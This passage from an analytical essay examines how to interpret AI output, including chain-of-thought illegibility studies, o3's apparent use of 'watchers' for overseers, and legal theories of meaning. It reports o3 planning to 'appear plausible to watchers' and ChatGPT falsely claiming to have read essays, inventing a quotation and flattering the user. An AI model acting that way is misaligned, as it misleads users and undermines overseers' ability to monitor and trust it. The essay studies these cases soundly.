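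In 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of the study in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so various companies can run the model for customers. Jose's study used one called Targon, and nostalgebraist sent the same questions to another, Novita. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with 4.30 in Jose's study.

| R1's results | Through Targon (Jose) | Through Novita (rerun) |
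|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The share of traces scoring 7 or more is nostalgebraist's count from Jose's data; the original paper gives 29.4%.)

Targon's version of R1 seems to have been faulty. A badly configured server can make R1 produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", text whose tokens look almost randomly chosen. Accuracy also differed in a way that supports this diagnosis. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. However, such faults can also garble final answers, and Jose found the final answers coherent. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare either host with an official version.

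Jose replied that he found the rerun convincing and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He added that his judge model had probably given high scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and using language models to detect it. Jose still thought that illegible text might help a model somewhat, even if clearer text would help it more. He had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness in 100 answers to each of 100 questions.

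The rerun matters because the original claim was about training. Training had finished before either company ran R1, so it can't explain why the same model wrote gibberish on one server and readable English on another. Without R1, the evidence for a general tendency comes mainly from o3 and its close relatives, along with R1-Zero and QwQ, which nostalgebraist didn't retest. The rerun doesn't undermine the finding about o3's vocabulary, because a badly configured server wouldn't make o3 use "aggregator" to mean an overseer more and more often as training progressed. But OpenAI keeps o3's raw traces private, so outsiders can't repeat that study as nostalgebraist repeated Jose's.

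### Newer models

Developers' reports from 2026 mostly describe compression. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes that model's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, as quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, reports some increase in illegible thinking, by which it generally means highly compressed reasoning rather than completely inscrutable text. Both descriptions fit the third explanation best.

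OpenAI, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), says it has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a warning from OpenAI that Astra's traces are substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models, meaning they are less useful for detecting what the model is doing. This doesn't show that Astra shares o3's vocabulary, because even a trace in flawless English is hard to monitor if it leaves out what the monitor is looking for.

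Legibility also depends on who is reading. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces by 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the tasks. Traces by the highest-performing models, and by the most efficient ones, were among the least helpful. This might be because strong models skip steps that weaker ones need, but the measure can't distinguish skipped steps from strange words.

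### What does "watchers" mean?

In a trace that 1a3orn quotes, o3 writes, "we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." A communal reader gives "watchers" its dictionary sense, people who watch, and gets surprisingly close to the intended meaning. She does worse with "they vantage", from another trace, because "vantage" isn't a verb. With "Redwood" she will say the model has misused a name, as Burge's patient misused "arthritis". She could instead treat the many copies of o3 as a community with its own jargon, but then she needs a reason to prefer their usage to everyone else's.

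A reader who follows Davidson builds a theory of how this speaker uses the word "watchers". The rest of the sentence in the trace suggests that watchers judge by appearances and can run tests, so they are probably people or programs that check the model's work. 1a3orn says they are people who might read the trace. The sentence doesn't support that, since someone can test a model's work without seeing its trace. A model that expected watchers to read its trace would also have little reason to describe there how it meant to look plausible. A commenter on the post took "watchers" as religious language, thinking of stories about supernatural beings that read minds. That is possible, but the mention of tests makes it less likely.

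Davidson's method can describe a pattern of use even if nobody intends a reader to recognise it, but the theory it produces may need revising for each version of the model, because the words' reference changed during training. Asking the model what its words mean may not help. When the researchers who trained small models asked one about its strange tokens, its answer was about other tokens.

To test the word's causal role, an experimenter could replace "watchers" with "overseers" in some copies of the trace and with "gardeners" in others, and let the model continue from each. If "gardeners" changed the continuations and "overseers" didn't, that would be good evidence that "watchers" functioned as a word for overseers. If neither changed them, the word had no detectable effect there, though it might still have a sense. OpenAI's report counts the word's uses but doesn't describe such an experiment.

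A reader who has learned the special sense of a word can also read it into passages that don't use it, much as Fish's students found religious meanings in a list of surnames. Another of o3's traces contains the line "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers." Jose sensibly suggested that a monitor familiar with the word "watchers" could flag such a passage for closer inspection, but the line itself doesn't show that the word refers to overseers, or to anything at all.

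Even in a clear sentence, "watchers" may have nothing to do with testing. Programmers use the word for software that detects when a file changes, and an airline might use it for customers who have asked for alerts about a fare. If the airline chatbot's trace contained "Watchers get 24 hours", an engineer who had been reading o3's traces might wrongly conclude from this sentence about a sale that the model expected a test.

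## Does one target serve every purpose?

An engineer investigating why a chatbot gave a bad answer may read the same sentence as a customer who wants a refund. Monists about interpretation think both readers have to get the same thing right, because interpretation has only one target. Pluralists think the right target depends on the reader's purpose.

Knapp and Michaels are the strictest monists, since they deny there is any choice to make. The philosopher of language Scott Soames holds a milder view about law. *Interpreting Legal Texts* (Soames 2007) treats the question of what a law says as one case of what determines the content of ordinary texts in general. If he is right, lawyers don't need a special kind of meaning, and advances in the study of language should help them.

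### Different aims

Robert Stecker, a modest intentionalist, has argued that monists and pluralists can both be right because critics interpret with different aims. One critic of Kafka's *Metamorphosis* may want to know what Kafka was doing when he wrote it. Her claims are true or false, and true claims can't contradict each other, so in principle the true ones combine into a single account. Another critic may want a way of reading the story that people today will find rewarding, and several incompatible readings could offer that. The first critic's standard applies to him only if he claims to be describing what Kafka did.

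The American constitutional lawyer Richard Fallon makes a similar case about law in *The Meaning of Legal “Meaning” and Its Implications*. He distinguishes six things lawyers may be referring to when they say what a law means, and illustrates them with the owner of a private park who tells her gatekeeper, "No vehicles are allowed in the park."

- Literal meaning comes from dictionaries and grammar, which leave it unclear whether a tricycle is a vehicle.
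- Contextual meaning includes what speaker and audience both take for granted. If another sign welcomes children of all ages, tricycles are probably allowed.
- Intended meaning is what the owner had in mind. If she had just been complaining about bicycles, she presumably meant to exclude them.
- Reasonable meaning matters when someone has a heart attack and an ambulance arrives. The owner never thought about ambulances, but a reasonable person wouldn't take her to have banned one in an emergency.
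- Interpreted meaning comes from later practice. If the gatekeeper has let an ice cream truck in all summer and the owner hasn't objected, the rule may now have an exception for it.
- Real conceptual meaning needs a different sign, "People of good character only". In the segregated American South, the owner and most white readers would have understood this to exclude Black people. A Black visitor of excellent character can reply that the sign asks for good character and that he has it.

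The visitor's argument resembles Putnam's about water, though Fallon uses gold as the example. If "good character" works the same way, everyone who put up or obeyed the sign could have been wrong about whom it let in.

Fallon argues that the rules of language don't select one of the six, because people speak of meaning in all these ways in ordinary conversation. Language does rule out some readings. If an emergency doctor tells a patient "You are not going to die" and the patient thinks he is immortal, he has misunderstood. But neither the visitor at the gate nor the gatekeeper who disagrees with him has made that sort of mistake. Fallon concludes that a judge has to decide which meaning the law ought to enforce, and should do so case by case.

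### One standard that selects different targets

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a different single standard, which he called constructive interpretation. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that a judge should look for a reading that fits the statutes and past decisions well enough and shows them in their best moral light. One of his examples is the case of Elmer Palmer, who poisoned his grandfather to make sure he would inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's law on wills made no exception for murderers, but in 1889 the state's highest court refused to let Palmer inherit. Dworkin thought the judges were right to interpret the law using the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

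Dworkin always applies the same standard, choosing the reading that shows the law at its best. That reading may follow the literal words in one case and the legislature's purpose in another. The target of interpretation can therefore vary, and Fallon is right to count Dworkin among those who choose between meanings case by case.

The value-maximising theory favours the readings that make a work most rewarding. Its defenders accept many correct readings but only one main aim of interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "maximising" doesn't imply a single best reading, since *Metamorphosis* has several rewarding ones, and suggests "value-enhancing" as a better name.

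Neither standard transfers well to chatbots. A judge has reason to look for the most favourable interpretation because she has to justify using the state's power against someone, and a theatregoer does because he wants a good evening. Someone checking a chatbot's answer has the opposite interest, since a reader who always interprets it favourably will overlook mistakes.

### One meaning with several uses

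A monist can reply that people with different purposes are only using one meaning in different ways. A farmer and a wedding planner may draw opposite conclusions from a weather forecast, but it predicts the same rain for both. Likewise, the monist can say that "No vehicles" does exclude the ambulance and that the gatekeeper should disobey it. Fallon accepts that the case can be described this way.

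The monist can also question whether courts are looking for meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, scholars disagree about whether legal interpretation seeks the linguistic meaning of a text, the best resolution of a dispute, or what a provision contributes to the content of the law. If it seeks either of the last two, a judge who departs from the words hasn't found a second meaning in them. The entry's *Notes to Legal Interpretation* recommend avoiding the phrase "legal meaning" because it confuses these things, and object that Fallon assumes without argument what the competing theories seek.

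This argument is convincing where each purpose adds facts to the same content, as with the forecast, but weaker where the purposes need different contents. An engineer comparing the airline's reply with the clerk's rule will count the 24 hours from booking, while a court asking what most customers would understand will count them from the reply. As with Knapp and Michaels, monists who call only one of these contents the meaning still face the same practical choice as pluralists.

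### "Every word"

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić analyse the conversation in detail. When she asked how it would know which essays were strongest, ChatGPT replied, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to one, and ChatGPT called the essay "stunning". Later it described her selection as "a fantastic spread" and offered to write part of her letter to the agent, although she hadn't asked for help with writing.

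Guinzburg then noticed that ChatGPT's comments on her latest essay didn't mention Madonna or Instagram, and asked whether it was actually reading what she sent. It answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and added that her description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it, though she had written no such description. When she objected, ChatGPT admitted that it hadn't been able to open an essay on Substack, but said that it could usually read posts on Medium. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read her Medium essays either.

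The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more cautious, saying in *LLMs* that ChatGPT "probably" wasn't reading the links. The invented quotation is good evidence that it hadn't read that essay, but only a record of what the system retrieved could settle the matter for all the links. Marcus also expected models that could open links to do better, so the conversation may be a poor guide to current systems. If Stone and Stojnić are right about the facts, each target supports a different verdict on "I am actually reading them—every word".

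On the textual view, the sentence is a false statement. A textualist needs only the context to see that "them" refers to the essays. If the model had received the essays, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had read them, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that it could read them as an editor does. But if it never received them, the sentence is false in any ordinary sense of "reading".

An intentionalist will ask whether it was a lie. Roughly, a liar says something he believes is false in order to make someone else believe it, so lying requires both a belief and an intention. Marcus writes that "lie after lie" came out of the machine, then takes this back in a note because he thinks language models don't really have intentions. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, even "false" holds only under a pretence. A hypothetical intentionalist can still describe the kind of author the words suggest,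 an assistant who skipped the reading and is trying to hide it. That imaginary assistant is lying, but there is nobody to hold responsible for the lie.

On the reader-relative view, what matters is the impression the sentence gave Guinzburg. She was already suspicious by then, so it may not have fooled her. ChatGPT's earlier promise to read like an editor probably did fool her, since she went on sending essays. A sentence can also mislead without being false. Even if ChatGPT could usually read posts on Medium, saying so in that conversation suggested that it had read hers.

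The sentence's communal meaning depends on the community. To English speakers in general, it is a report about reading. AI researchers already knew of such behaviour and had words for inventing supporting details ("hallucination") and for telling users what they want to hear ("sycophancy"), so they might not have taken "every word" seriously as a report. If the public came to share their attitude, the sentence could acquire an interpreted meaning, like the rule about the ice cream truck, and mean little more than "Here are my comments."

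Two other verdicts depend on both what the sentence says and facts about the system. One is that the sentence reports a process that did not occur. Reaching that verdict requires comparing the sentence with what ChatGPT did, much as researchers compare a reasoning trace with the process behind an answer. The other is that the sentence reflects a design fault, meaning that the developers built or trained the system in a way that made such sentences likely. Stone and Stojnić think sycophancy is a natural side effect of training on human ratings, because raters often prefer supportive responses to disappointing ones, even when the raters are mistaken.

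### Which verdicts need an intention?

Stone and Stojnić imagine three machines that would produce the same conversation. One is secretly run by an evil demon, who is supernaturally fast but otherwise has a human mind. Another retrieves passages and joins them by simple paraphrasing, with no goals of its own. The third is the real one, which they call "an incomprehensible pile of linear algebra".

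If none of the three has read the essays, "every word" is false in all three cases, and equally misleading, because Guinzburg sees the same words on her screen. It describes a process that didn't occur and shows that something is wrong with the service. These judgments don't depend on an intention behind the sentence. Stone and Stojnić conclude that people judging what a system does well or badly should apply the same standard to all three.

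That is right for most purposes, but we can accuse only the demon of lying without further argument. We can't accuse the paraphrasing program of it, and people disagree about the real system. The difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to trust the machine next time. A demon who lied about reading the essays might lie about anything, whereas the program might be reliable once someone repaired its access to the links.

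### Matching targets to purposes

Someone who wants to check whether an answer is true should use its textual meaning in context. Different people can work out this meaning without access to the system, and they will usually agree on it. A stricter rule that allowed only words whose reference doesn't depend on an intention would gain nothing. As Stone and Stojnić point out, it would force ChatGPT to replace "because I never saw them" with a longer sentence that repeated the references to Madonna and Instagram, and the conversation would be just as bad.

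Interpreters who target textual meaning can miss much of what is misleading. Fact-checkers separate facts from opinions, so they would not challenge ChatGPT's use of "stunning". Stone and Stojnić think the word normally expresses the speaker's own judgement and implies that the speaker knows the work. A careful textualist could therefore object to it, but an ordinary fact-check would miss one of the most misleading things ChatGPT wrote.

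A court assigning liability should ask what a reasonable reader would have understood, because the harm comes through readers' understanding. As in *Walters* and *Moffatt*, the result depends on what that reader knew. Suppose a writer had paid for this service and lost an opportunity because of its advice. A reasonable person in her position might have relied on the promise to read like an editor, but not on anything ChatGPT wrote after she had caught it inventing a quotation. Under this standard, unusually trusting people may be misled just as badly and receive no compensation.

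Judging honesty is harder. Stone and Stojnić quote a definition from AI developers, who say that honest models "shouldn't fabricate information or mislead the user". By that standard, ChatGPT was dishonest regardless of what was going on inside it. But a stopped clock also misleads people, and we don't call it dishonest. If honesty is more than accuracy, judging it means comparing what a system conveys with what it takes to be true. That requires intended meaning, or at least the closest thing to it that the system has.

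An experimenter could run the conversation many times, half with working links and half with broken ones. If ChatGPT claimed to have read every word equally often in both, the claim would not depend on whether it had read the text, and "lie" would probably be the wrong word. If researchers found that the model had internally represented the failure to open the link and made the claim anyway, the accusation of lying would be much stronger, though they would still need evidence that it aimed to deceive. The drawback of this target is that there may be no answer, or none that anyone can find. Until there is one, it would be better to call such a system unreliable.

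An engineer diagnosing how an answer came about should look for causes and treat the words only as clues. ChatGPT's own diagnosis, that Substack restricts access, was just more output, and Stone and Stojnić say that its explanations had little basis in fact. The engineer would do better to start with the record of what the system retrieved, and then change one thing at a time, as in the tests of causal role. This takes time and access that most users don't have. The result also doesn't establish what Guinzburg was entitled to believe.

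A regulator or critic who wants to hold a developer to account has to consider how users in general take such replies, because the developer is responsible for a pattern of replies and not for one sentence. Some of those replies, such as ChatGPT's offer to help write the letter, make no claim that could be true or false. Stone and Stojnić class such offers and the flattery as a deceptive pattern, a design that manipulates people into using a product more or thinking too highly of it. They compare it to the design of addictive slot machines. In their view, the flattery would have been wrong even if ChatGPT could judge essays and had found Guinzburg's stunning.

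The developer's intentions also matter here, but they concern the product rather than what a sentence means. Stone and Stojnić say that ChatGPT seems designed to keep people talking to it. That is a reasonable inference from the conversation, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted. Judging the developer by communal meaning also creates a problem, because if users become so used to flattery that they stop believing it, the developer will look less blameworthy without having improved anything.

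| Purpose | Target | Verdict on "every word" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking truth | Textual meaning in context | False | Misses flattery and misleading truths |
| Assigning liability | What a reasonable reader would understand | Misleading, until she had reason to doubt it | No help for unusually trusting readers |
| Judging honesty | What the system meant, if anything | Not shown to be a lie | There may be no answer |
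| Diagnosing the cause | Causal role, not meaning | A report of reading that didn't happen, with its cause still to be found | Needs access and experiments |
| Holding the developer to account | What users in general take from such replies | Part of a faulty design | Cynical users make the developer look better |

### Choosing the convenient target

The obvious danger of pluralism is that people will pick whichever target suits them. If a chatbot's developer is accused of lying, they can say that nobody meant the chatbot's sentence, and if accused of misleading people, they can point to the exact words of a disclaimer. Critics can also switch targets, treating a chatbot as a liar when it is wrong and as a mindless text generator when somebody praises it.

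A pluralist can answer that the purpose determines the target and that readers often can't choose their purpose. A court deciding on compensation can't choose to consider only how the software works. This is a good answer for courts and engineers, whose jobs set their purposes, but a weaker one for a columnist or a company's press office.

Fallon is more exposed to the objection, because his judge chooses between meanings case by case, when she already knows who will win under each. He replies that this "need not be lawless" and that textualists make the same sort of choice, although some claim not to. The second point may well be true, but it doesn't make the practice safer.

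Purposes can also conflict in a single reading. The gatekeeper facing the Black visitor may want both to follow her employer's instructions and to treat him justly, but she can only let him in or keep him out. The developers' definition of honesty creates a similar conflict for someone who has to give a system one score for honesty. They must decide how to count a reply that is accurate but misleading, and the definition includes no rule for weighing its accuracy against its misleading effect.

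The conflict between targets is harmless when nobody needs a single answer. A reviewer can report that "every word" was false, that it could mislead a trusting user and that nobody has shown it to be a lie. But an airline that has to decide whether to refund a ticket needs a single answer.

### Declaring the target in advance

One remedy is to make readers declare their target before they start. A reviewer who has said she will judge a text's truth by its words can't switch to the author's intentions when the result embarrasses her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Hermeneutics* describes a school of legal thought that treats openness about how one interprets as the main way to reach better readings. Even if declaring a target doesn't improve the reading, it lets others see the choice and argue with it.

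But people can declare a convenient target as easily as they can adopt one without noticing. An airline could state in its terms of use that its chatbot's replies mean whatever its policy page says. Every false reply would then count as true, and customers would bear the cost. A declaration is therefore worth little unless someone who doesn't share the declarer's interest can reject it.

Declaring a target also doesn't resolve a conflict of purposes. It shows which purpose the reader put first, but the reader still needs a reason for that ranking. Fallon objects further that nobody can foresee every case, and he calls it "stark hubris" to commit to one kind of meaning in advance. A gatekeeper who had promised to follow the literal words, for example, would have to turn the ambulance away.

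A sensible compromise is for the reader to declare a default target and allow exceptions, provided that she gives a reason she would also accept when it worked against her. The gatekeeper can easily meet this condition, since she would admit an ambulance whoever was ill. A developer who says that his chatbot's false statements mean nothing because nobody meant them would find it harder to meet. He would have to accept that its correct answers also mean nothing, and he could no longer advertise them as information.
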